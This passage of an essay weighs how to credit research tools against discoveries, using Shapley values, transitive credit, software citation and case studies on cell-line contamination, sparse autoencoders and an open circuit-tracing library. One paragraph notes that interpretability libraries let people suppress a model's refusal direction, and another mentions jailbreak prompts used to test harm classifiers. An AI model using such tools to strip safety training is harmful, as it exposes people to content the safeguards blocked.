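Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $S$ is any group that includes contributor $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group could produce without anyone else. The term in square brackets is $i$'s but-for value within the group. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which the rest of the group joins first and $i$ joins next.

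Now add a second library that works just as well. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Library A adds | Library B adds | Researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, researcher | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, researcher | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, researcher, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, researcher, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Researcher, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **8** |

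Each library's but-for value is now 0, because the researcher could have used the other one. But the study needed one of them, so but-for values can understate a group's contribution as well as overstate it. Nuño Sempere (2019) makes the same point about calculus in *Shapley values*. If Newton and Leibniz would each have developed it without the other, both have a but-for value of 0, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

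The researcher gets 8 because nobody else could have taken that place. With $k$ equally good libraries, the researcher adds the full 12 in every order except those in which they come first, so their share is $k/(k+1)$ of the result. With three libraries, that is 9 units for the researcher and 1 for each library. Sempere describes hiring in the same way, with one organisation offering a post to several equally good applicants. Two applicants get a sixth of the value each and the organisation gets two thirds. (For seven applicants he gives the organisation 85.7%, but that is the figure for six; it should be 87.5%.)

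### One library and a hundred researchers

Now suppose there is only one library, and 100 researchers each use it for a separate study worth 12 units. Because the studies don't affect each other, the Shapley shares can be calculated for each study separately and then added up. The library gets 6 units from each study, or 600 of the 1,200 total, and each researcher gets 6.

This is a good argument for rewarding shared infrastructure generously. The library gets no more credit for any one study than the researcher does, but its total across the hundred studies is a hundred times what any researcher receives. A field that gives prizes only to the best of those studies would leave the largest single contribution unrewarded.

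But the library's credit of 600 depends on every study needing it. Suppose each researcher could have produced 9 of the 12 units with home-made code. The library then adds only 3 units to each study and gets half of that, for a total of 150, while each researcher gets 10.5. If every study needs a library but an equally good rival exists, the library's total is 200. If the library only draws progress bars, its total is close to zero. Sorting uses into essential, time-saving and incidental therefore matters more than the choice of formula.

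Shapley values also respond less than but-for values to how soon a substitute appears. Take the invented library that saves three researcher-weeks on each of 100 projects a year, over five years. Assume that once the substitute exists, either library would do, and that both count as contributors from then on:

| When the equally good substitute appears | But-for value in researcher-weeks | Shapley value in researcher-weeks |
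|---|---|---|
| After six months | 150 | 300 |
| After 18 months | 450 | 400 |
| Not within the five years | 1,500 | 750 |

In the last row, the Shapley value is lower than the but-for value because the users get half the credit. In the first row, it is twice the but-for value because the library is still credited with a share of the savings that users would have had without it.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between tools and discoveries. The hypothetical finding saves other groups 100 researcher-weeks a year. If a rival team would have published it six months later, its but-for value is 50 researcher-weeks and its Shapley value over five years is 100. If the library would otherwise have arrived 18 months later, it is worth nine times as much as the finding by but-for value and four times as much by Shapley value. Either measure is defensible, but only if it is used for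 both the tool and the discovery.

### Parfit's objection to counting shares

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that people who want to do the most good should ignore their share of a joint result. He imagined a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people on a platform can raise the lift and save them all, but five are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone.

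If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 20 lives. That is more than the ten people one of them could save alone, so someone who counts shares will join the others, and those ten will die needlessly. In a second version, only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 others alone. Each person's share of the miners is now 25 lives, so someone who counts shares will leave to save the 50, and the hundred miners will die.

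But-for values give the right answer in both cases, since joining saves nobody in the first and a hundred people in the second. Parfit accepted that each of the four rescuers then counts as saving all hundred lives. He saw no objection, because each does so with the others' help.

Both situations are common in software. A programmer who joins a library that already has plenty of maintainers adds little, like the fifth rescuer, even if the library brings them a lot of credit. A maintainer who leaves for a more prominent project when nobody else can keep the old one working is like the rescuer who abandons the other three.

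Parfit thought that we sometimes have to consider what people do together, as well as each person's act. If five people stand on the platform, they save the miners together, although none of them makes a difference individually. He held that people can be right to think they ought to do something that benefits nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. The makers of the two equally good libraries are in this position.

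According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston argued that Parfit's claim about sets of acts commits him to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which contradicts his reasons for rejecting shares. This is a serious problem for a theory of right and wrong, but less of one for a funder, who can ask what would happen if neither library were funded.

### Sempere's case for Shapley values, and the replies

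Sempere's main argument is that people who each maximise their own but-for value can produce less good in total. In his example, taken from Rohin Shah, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If both choose the large project, each has a but-for value of 15, which looks better than 10, but the two small projects would have produced 20 units in total. The Shapley value of each donor's gift to the large project is only 7.5, so donors who maximise Shapley value will choose the small projects. Two engineers could make the same mistake when deciding whether to write one large tool together or a small one each.

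The philosopher Toby Ord replied that Shapley values make sense only while the other people's decisions are still "live". If the first donor has already paid for half of the large project, the second should complete it, because that adds 15 units and giving elsewhere adds only 10. Defenders of Shapley values can reasonably answer that a payment already made is a fact about the world, so the first donor is no longer a player. But that leaves only one player, and for one player the Shapley value and the but-for value are the same.

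In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim called the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to handle cooperation. He argued that charities that count only their counterfactual value claim too much credit and try to get other funders to pay instead of working with them.

A commenter answered with an example about three teams that could each attempt the same project. Success is worth 8, each attempt costs 2, and each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding:

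| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

With three teams, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit, which is positive, so all three go ahead, although one or two teams would have been better. Vasco Grilo, who had corrected the commenter's arithmetic, pointed out that a real team would compare its Shapley value with what else it could do, not with doing nothing. But the but-for calculation shows directly that the third team shouldn't go ahead, because it adds 1 unit of expected value at a cost of 2.

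Manheim eventually agreed with another commenter that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to do, and edited the post. He also maintained that "just model counterfactuals better" doesn't help people who don't know what the others will do. He has a point, since a counterfactual value depends on a guess about everyone else's plans. Teams that share a goal and can talk to each other can avoid guessing by agreeing on how many of them should try.

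### Choosing what to do and rewarding what people did

A funder deciding whether to pay a maintainer for another year should consider how much difference the money would make, accounting for any change in what other funders do. The maintainer's share of the credit for past studies is relevant only as evidence of skill.

A committee that divided a fixed prize by but-for values could have to pay 24 units for a result worth 12, or pay nothing to the makers of two equally good libraries even though the researcher needed one of them. Shapley values add up to the sum available and treat equal contributions equally, so they are a sensible starting point for rewards.

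Rewards for past work also affect what people do next. If committees reward people by Shapley value, someone who copies an existing library can earn 200 units from the hundred studies without changing any of them. If they reward people by but-for value, a toolmaker loses all credit when an equally good tool appears, which gives them a reason to make their own tool hard to leave, perhaps by using a file format that no other program can read. A committee could reduce the incentive to copy by giving a copy no credit for studies finished before it came out, and little credit for later studies unless it offered something new.

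The shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. If two programmers wrote the single library and both were essential, each study has three essential contributors, who get 4 units each. The programmers together then get 8 units per study instead of 6. Sempere found the same effect in an invented vaccination campaign, where a charity's reminders persuaded 500,000 more people to use a government's clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten essential agencies.

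Calculating Shapley values for real research would also require a lot of guesswork. Ten contributors can form 1,023 different groups, and someone would have to estimate what each group could have produced, though almost none of them ever existed. Practical schemes rely on simpler judgments.

### Transitive credit

A researcher who cites a library gives no credit to the other software that the library needs. Katz (2014), in *Transitive Credit as a Means to Address Social and Technological Concerns*, proposed a system that would pass some credit down the chain. Katz and Smith (2014), in *Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD*, explain how it would work:

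1. Each new paper, program or dataset comes with a list of everyone and everything that contributed to it, including software and people whom authors usually only thank.
2. The person who submits it gives each item on the list a weight, and the weights add up to 100%.
3. A computer multiplies the weights along each chain to find what every indirect contributor should receive.

In their example, three developers write a program that needs four libraries. A scientist uses the program for a paper and gives it 25% of the credit. A second paper then extends the first and gives it 10%:

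| Contributor | Share of the program | Share of the first paper | Share of the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead developer | 50% | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| Second developer | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Third developer | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Each of the four libraries | 5% | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| Author of the first paper | – | 75% | 7.5% |

Small shares of credit add up across many papers. If a program received 25% of the credit for each of 400 papers, and its lead developer received half of that, the developer would have credit equal to 50 whole papers.

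The weights are opinions, though, and the scheme doesn't require them to reflect what would have happened without the tool. If TransformerLens's maintainers divided credit equally among its 22 dependencies, tqdm would again count as much as PyTorch.

Transitive credit would also give authors a reason to undercredit tools, because every percentage point that goes to a tool comes out of someone else's share, whereas a citation takes nothing from the author. An author could also steer credit toward their own earlier work. Katz and Smith's illustrative list for their own paper gives each of them 25%, an earlier article by Katz 30%, a blog post by Smith 15% and a program in Smith's GitHub account 4%, which leaves 1% for anyone else. They shortened the list for space, and the paper does build on their earlier ideas, but a less scrupulous author could use the same numbers without that justification.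 A developer could also split one library into several packages, hoping each would get its own weight.

There is little sign that anyone uses the scheme. *Software Citation Implementation Challenges* (2019) calls it a valuable idea but sets it aside as out of scope. *Biomedical Open Source Software* (2024) says that assigning such credit is still an unsolved problem, partly because citation information is missing for much of the software in a typical chain.

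### Contributor-role statements

Many journals now ask who did what, usually through the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles such as software, methodology and validation. When authors submit a paper, they assign each person one or more roles, and the journal publishes these roles with the paper.

CRediT is used much more widely than transitive credit. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites Allen and colleagues, who found CRediT roles in about 850,000 papers from 2024, or 22.5% of that year's publications with full text available in a large database. The roles should also become easier to collect automatically. In *A Look at the “Story of Crossref’s Metadata Development”*, Price (2026) relays an announcement that Crossref, which registers identifiers for journal articles, would soon accept CRediT roles in its records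 and allow several roles per person.

These statements help a programmer on the research team whose name would otherwise be overlooked in the middle of the author list, but not the maker of an outside library, who isn't on the list. They also usually list people's roles but not how much each person did. Some journals ask for percentages, but *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) points out that these are highly subjective and that co-authors often disagree about them.

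The same article warns that people can claim authorship on the strength of a vague role or a trivial contribution. *Beyond authorship* (2025) notes that editors can rarely tell, because they struggle to check who did what. A toolmaker could exploit this by demanding a place on every paper in exchange for access or help. Making toolmakers authors can be legitimate, since an experiment may depend on people who spent years building its equipment. But if every paper lists everyone who worked on the equipment, a hiring committee can no longer learn much about any of them from the author list.

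### Software citation

Citing software directly is the simplest scheme, and the only one of the three designed for outside tools already in wide use. Under the principles published by FORCE11, a scholarly communication group, authors should cite software on the same basis as papers. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. The developer archives each version with a service that gives it a permanent identifier, and adds a file explaining how to cite it. The user then cites the exact version in their paper's reference list.

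Van-Lane and colleagues recommend that researchers cite the main packages they used directly, plus any deeper dependency that played a distinctive or dominant part in the results, and list the remaining dependencies in a separate file that records the software environment. This roughly separates essential uses from incidental ones, though each author must still judge which is which.

Researchers who do cite software usually cite an article about it, and an article's author list is fixed on publication. TransformerLens has had several maintainers since 2022, and a citation to an article from that year would leave out anyone who joined later.

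A citation also counts the same whether the tool made the study possible or only saved a few hours of work. Van-Lane and colleagues suggest recording whether a paper merely mentions a tool, uses it, builds on it or extends it. They accept that developers can game citation counts, perhaps by asking users to cite three papers for one program. They want committees to also consider downloads and stars, but those are even easier to inflate.

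Credit rules can also affect which tools exist. Mockus describes a 2011 study in which Howison and Herbsleb traced the software behind three scientific papers through 28 interviews. Scientists routinely relied on shared infrastructure that they never cited, including a software collection that served more than 140 laboratories. Howison and Herbsleb predicted that rewarding publications over software work would lead to too many independent packages and too little collaboration on shared ones. Better citation may not fix this by itself, because a programmer who releases a new library gets their name on it, while one who spends the same month repairing an old library may get no mention.

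## Subtracting the harm a shared tool can do

A widely used tool can lower the value of a field's work. An error in the tool can spoil the results of everyone who relies on it. The tool can also draw researchers away from better questions, or help people do things its makers would have wanted to prevent. Usage counts don't show any of this harm, because they include the researchers the tool misleads.

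### Errors that users share

The best-documented case comes from cancer research. In 1951 a Baltimore hospital took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, and they became HeLa, a cell line that laboratories around the world still use. HeLa cells grow so fast that a few stray ones can take over another culture. Weiskirchen (2026), in *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, recounts how Stanley Gartler reported in 1967 that HeLa had taken over 18 supposedly different cell lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later found it in more than 40. Colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment, and in 1981 the journal *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism. The international register of misidentified lines now includes about 150 that HeLa contaminated. One of them, HEp-2, appears in 8,497 papers, often as a model of throat cancer, although HeLa came from a cancer of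 the cervix.

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers on 451 misidentified cell lines, not only those contaminated by HeLa. They found 32,755 papers, just under 0.8% of all papers about cells, though up to 10% of the matches may be false. They estimated that other papers had cited these more than 500,000 times. Many of the conclusions may still hold, since some experiments would give much the same result in any human cancer cell. The $28 billion a year often mentioned in discussions of the problem is an estimate for all irreproducible research in the United States.

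Reporting an error in a shared tool doesn't necessarily stop researchers from repeating it. In 2001 researchers reported that a prostate cancer line called ALVA-31 was actually PC-3, another prostate cancer line. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31. Of these, 20 used the cells and only two mentioned the mistake. One team wanted to show that its result wasn't peculiar to ALVA-31, so it repeated the experiment in PC-3, which was the same cell line.

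*Cell line authentication* reports that a journal checked 4,138 human cell lines in submitted manuscripts and found that 5.2% were misidentified. HeLa was the contaminant in 44% of those cases. An identity test costs less than €40, so cost can't be the main reason the problem persists. An estimate of HeLa's value should probably subtract only part of this harm, because other cells caused more than half of the errors and might have spread further without HeLa.

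A software library can cause the same trouble. Suppose it labels activations as coming from before a step in the model when they come from after it. Every group that uses the library gets the same wrong numbers, so the groups reproduce each other's results and take the agreement as confirmation. Home-made code probably contains more mistakes in total, but different groups make different ones and may notice when their results conflict. If home-made code would spoil 5% of projects, and a library has a 2% chance of containing an error that spoils all of them, the library does less damage on average, but the damage comes all at once and is harder to detect.

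An evaluator can look for shared errors by rerunning a sample of published findings with an unrelated library, for example using NNsight to check work done with TransformerLens. Release notes also list errors maintainers have fixed. The evaluator can then count the projects that used the affected versions and ask whether their authors rechecked the results.

A released set of SAEs can also have a flaw that affects every user. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for a version of Gemma 2 trained to hold conversations. Its makers trained these SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of the Google DeepMind team behind the release, later got better results on a conversational task by training on real conversations. An outsider who had tried the original SAEs on such a task might have blamed the poor results on SAEs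 in general. This problem is milder than a mislabelled cell line, because the SAEs came from the right model.

### Research that follows the tool

Even a tool that works perfectly can lead people to study what it makes easy. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even when everyone is rational.

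In one version of their model, five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. They know only that each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone sees the first round's results before choosing again, and people who choose the same project each get its full value. They each try a different project in the first round, then all move to the best one. Each person earns 14.6 on average over the two rounds, and the group has a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15.

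Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12, while trying an unknown project first earns 11.4 on average if everyone else takes the known one. Everyone therefore chooses the known project, and nobody finds a better one. They each end up with 12 instead of 14.6 because most of the benefit of exploring goes to other people.

In an experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, 180 participants searched for gems behind five imaginary mountains. Revealing the location of a medium-value gem cut a group's earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding the most valuable gem by 56%, compared with revealing nothing. Revealing a low-value gem had no significant effect, and revealing the most valuable one helped. The harm disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain, which suggests that strong competition encourages people to explore.

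They then looked at research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. By 2000, scientists had found a moderately promising gene for some of these diseases and only weak candidates for others. The diseases with a moderately promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterwards, and such a find delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. An earlier draft of the paper put the delay at 1.6 years, so its size is uncertain.

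Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, is an example. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the disease and one gene, which then attracted much of the research. Scientists didn't find the gene that actually causes the disease until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, the early leads were weak, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. Researchers had published a similar number of papers on each disease.

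Diseases with a moderately promising gene might simply have been harder to solve. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if laboratory mice have it too, because the research is cheaper. Whether those shared genes are promising for a particular disease is largely luck, and the results held up when the comparison relied on that luck. This is also the study's closest link to research tools, since laboratory mice are tools that affect which genes people study first. The rest of the evidence concerns earlier findings, so it applies to software only by analogy.

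If the analogy holds, the most harmful tools are good enough to stop researchers from looking for alternatives but worse than the ones they would have found. Researchers soon abandon a useless tool, and an excellent one is worth the attention it gets.

An evaluator can ask users what they would have studied if every topic had been equally easy, and check whether people tried fewer other methods after the tool was released. If few papers compare the tool with a simple alternative, that is also a warning sign.

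### Sparse autoencoders as a test case

SAEs may have been this kind of tool for interpretability. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They compared SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations using labelled examples. The test included new kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

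The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. Other groups' negative results also influenced the decision. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. They recall in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they were "initially tricked" by good results that disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative for comparison.

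Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test provided little evidence about SAEs in particular, since even a perfect SAE might not lead to a much better classifier. Marks thought it tested whether classifiers handle new kinds of data better when they rely on only a few concepts, and that the arguments for expecting this were fairly weak. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the test was only one of several reasons for the change. SAEs had many other known flaws, the team member said, and finding good uses for them should not have been so hard if they were as good as people had hoped. Marks is probably right about the test, but the other flaws and the difficulty of finding good uses are harder to dismiss.

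A 2026 study raised doubts about the scores that people use to judge SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained normal SAEs and compared them with others in which they had kept some parts random or nearly random:

| Test (higher is better) | Normal SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Having features that match a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
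| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This shows that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, because in one of the partly random versions each feature's direction could still move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, and the rest of the SAE trained normally. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of these features, and the best recovered 43%.

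*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that many apparent disagreements come from differences in the task and in what researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with. For example, in a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple method that works directly on the activations scored 84.5, while its SAE version scored 42.3. The SAE may not account for the whole gap, because the two methods edited different layers.

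The largest teams have also changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a broader move by Google DeepMind's team away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

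According to Lindsey's update, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the update isn't a verdict on SAEs. It also describes new needs. Models can now solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers need other ways to notice bad behaviour.

None of this shows how much research SAEs displaced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a newer approach, which trains one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. If researchers could have developed it two years earlier by spending less time on SAEs, the delay did a lot of harm. But the approach might not have worked with the weaker models of the time, and the work on SAEs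 may have helped inspire it.

### What open SAEs made easier to find out

Open tools also helped people discover the weaknesses of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues, who worked at universities and research institutes, used an open model, an open training library and SAEBench's public tests, and trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one GPU. The DeepMind team's tests started from the SAEs in Gemma Scope and came out seven months after its release. If the large companies had kept their SAEs and code private, outsiders would have seen mainly the promising examples in published papers, and enthusiasm for SAEs might have lasted longer.

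An evaluator should separate the effects of Gemma Scope from those of the earlier finding that SAEs work, which produced most of the enthusiasm. Gemma Scope probably drew more people into SAE research, but it also made the method easier to test, and it isn't clear which effect was larger.

SAEs remain useful for some purposes. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. Simpler methods might also have revealed this, but SAEs made it quick to find. Marks and several of the DeepMind researchers also see SAEs as useful for suggesting explanations to test by other methods. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called them "a valuable tool".

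### Uses that the toolmaker did not want

Anyone can use an open tool made for safety research, including people who want to make models less safe. A library that lets researchers study a model's refusal direction also lets other people suppress that direction in an open model. Barez and colleagues include malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability.

A more general worry is that these tools speed up AI development as a whole. People use them for ordinary products. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that uses an SAE to remove information about which language a text is in, so that a search can find relevant documents in any language. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire, an interpretability company, about an acquisition or partnership. This is evidence of commercial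 interest, but nobody seems to have measured how much, if at all, interpretability tools have sped up AI development.

The effect is probably small, because a company gains little from SAEs on tasks where a linear probe works just as well, and the largest developers can build their own tools, as Anthropic did with Garcon. But a small effect on a large industry can still matter. If 50,000 people worked on AI development and a library made them 0.01% more productive, the gain would be 260 researcher-weeks a year. That is close to the 300 a year that the invented library saves its intended users, but a 0.01% change would be far too small to detect.

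People disagree about whether faster development is a harm, and some of the uses that speed it up also make products safer. An evaluator should list this effect separately so that readers can apply their own judgement. For evidence, the evaluator could sort a sample of the projects that depend on the tool by purpose, and ask commercial users what they would have used instead.

### Putting the harm into the estimate

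The earlier formula for a tool's value already has a place for misdirected effort. It includes $b$, the value of each new project compared with what the same researchers would have done otherwise, and $b$ can be negative. The other two harms need terms of their own:

$$V_{\text{net}} = n\,s\,D + m\,b\,D + n\,s'\,(T - D) - C - (e - e')\,k - U$$

Here $e$ is the number of wrong results the tool's users produce, $e'$ is the number they would have produced without it, $k$ is the harm each wrong result does to the field, and $U$ is the harm from unwanted uses.

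Take the invented library again, with 100 projects a year and an equally good substitute after 18 months, so that the third term is zero. As before, 80 of the projects would have gone ahead anyway and 20 are new. This time, assume that each new project is worth five researcher-weeks less to the field than the work it replaced. Assume also that a hidden error leads to ten wrong results before the maintainers fix it, while home-made code would have led to five:

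| | Calculation | Researcher-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on projects that would have gone ahead anyway | 80 × 3 × 1.5 | +360 |
| New projects | 20 × (−5) × 1.5 | −150 |
| Writing and maintaining the library | 60 + 20 × 1.5 | −90 |
| Extra wrong results | (10 − 5) × 20 | −100 |
| Unwanted uses | A judgement | −15 |
| **Net value** | | **5** |

The library is credited with 150 projects but has added almost nothing. This result depends heavily on the value of the new projects. The net value would be 95 if each were worth only two weeks less than the work it replaced, and −85 if each were worth eight weeks less.

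An equally good substitute would have drawn people to the same topics and served the same unwanted users, so those harms count against the tool only for the 18 months before the substitute would have appeared. An error specific to one tool can do damage for much longer, as the one in ALVA-31 did for 15 years after researchers had exposed it.

### Discoveries that mislead

An influential but mistaken discovery can do the same kind of harm. If a paper persuades 25 groups to each spend four weeks a year on an explanation that turns out to be wrong, its yearly value $w$ is −100 researcher-weeks. If someone refutes it after 18 months, the total is −150, however many citations it has. But if another team would have published the same mistake six months later, the paper is responsible for only 50 of those lost weeks.

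Superposition, the idea that led many researchers to SAEs, could turn out to be an example. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for it. Much of that evidence came from an older image model whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, researchers could have studied their neurons directly, and much of the work on SAEs was unnecessary.

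Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information describes the research as controversial. It is too early to assign superposition a negative value, but a current estimate should allow for the possibility.

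## A worked comparison: the open circuit-tracing library and a finding about planning in language models

In March 2025 Anthropic published evidence that one of its language models chooses a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it. Two months later Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open library that lets other people do the same kind of analysis on open models. The finding and the library came from the same line of research and overlapping teams, so they are easier to compare than a tool and a discovery from different fields.

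### How attribution graphs work

Both depend on attribution graphs, the diagrams of how a model's features combine to produce an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Circuit Tracing*. Each graph covers a single prompt, and researchers make it in four steps:

1. They train transcoders for the model. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input it takes what goes into a block of neurons and predicts what comes out, using a few active features.
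2. They replace the neurons with these features and add an error term wherever the prediction is wrong, so that the copy matches the original on that prompt.
3. They hold fixed the parts of the model that move information between words. The effect of one feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then simply $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
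4. They discard weak connections, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

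### What the finding and the library added

Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for a chosen word into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

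According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic research fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The Neuronpedia team built a web page where anyone can make a graph without writing code. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that no public version of the algorithm existed when they began. Their library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open work on similar graphs. They also released transcoders for several open models, which may save users more time than the code does. Storing the activations needed to train a set of transcoders for a one-billion-parameter model can take more than 130 terabytes.

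### Who used the library

By August 2025 people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to a survey of the field by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at five organisations. Making a graph requires no code, so many of them were probably just trying it out.

Research projects are better evidence of use. At least seven had used the library, its graphs or its transcoders by September 2026:

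- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced circuits in five models from the Qwen-3 family.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts Hanna and colleagues' version of the method to a model that also takes images.
- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, in a format that Neuronpedia can display.
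- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for the same job and tests them on 15 graphs from Hanna and colleagues.
- Circuit-Motifs, which Lin and colleagues describe, searches Neuronpedia's graphs for recurring patterns.
- Researchers at Meta trained their own transcoders and helped to make the library support them.
- Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, used transcoders that the library's developers had trained, and checked a separate implementation against the library. All 90 of the features compared were the same.

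That is about five projects a year. The true number is probably several times higher, because no search finds every user and some projects never lead to a paper. But Hanna wrote both the library and the first paper on the list.

A text search could also overcount uses of the library. *WASD* (2026) uses "Circuit Tracer" as the name of Anthropic's whole method, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator using its own transcoders. Papers like these are evidence of the method's influence, but they don't show that anyone needed this library.

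### How soon the rivals came

EleutherAI independently released a library, Attribute, within ten weeks of circuit-tracer. By then Goodfire had also written a private version. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how its researchers trained transcoders for GPT-2 and wrote their own code to make and prune the graphs, but used Anthropic's open software to display them.

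Researchers could also use an older, simpler algorithm from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which follows only the strongest paths through the transcoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) came out more than four months after circuit-tracer but adapted this older algorithm.

More alternatives followed in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces circuits through neurons without training a transcoder, and gets similar results on one of Anthropic's case studies. *ADAG* builds a complete pipeline on that approach. *CLT-Forge* is another open library for transcoders and attribution graphs.

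Circuit-tracer has nevertheless stayed in use, and its developers have kept working on it. Its release notes list two new versions in February 2026.

### What followed the finding

Six papers followed up on the planning result in the 18 months after it appeared, or about four a year. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turned it into general criteria for deciding whether a model plans. The other five tested it on open models and came to different conclusions.

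Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan*, found evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, and needed no transcoders. Maar reported on Manifund, a grants website, that the computing cost $600 to $800.

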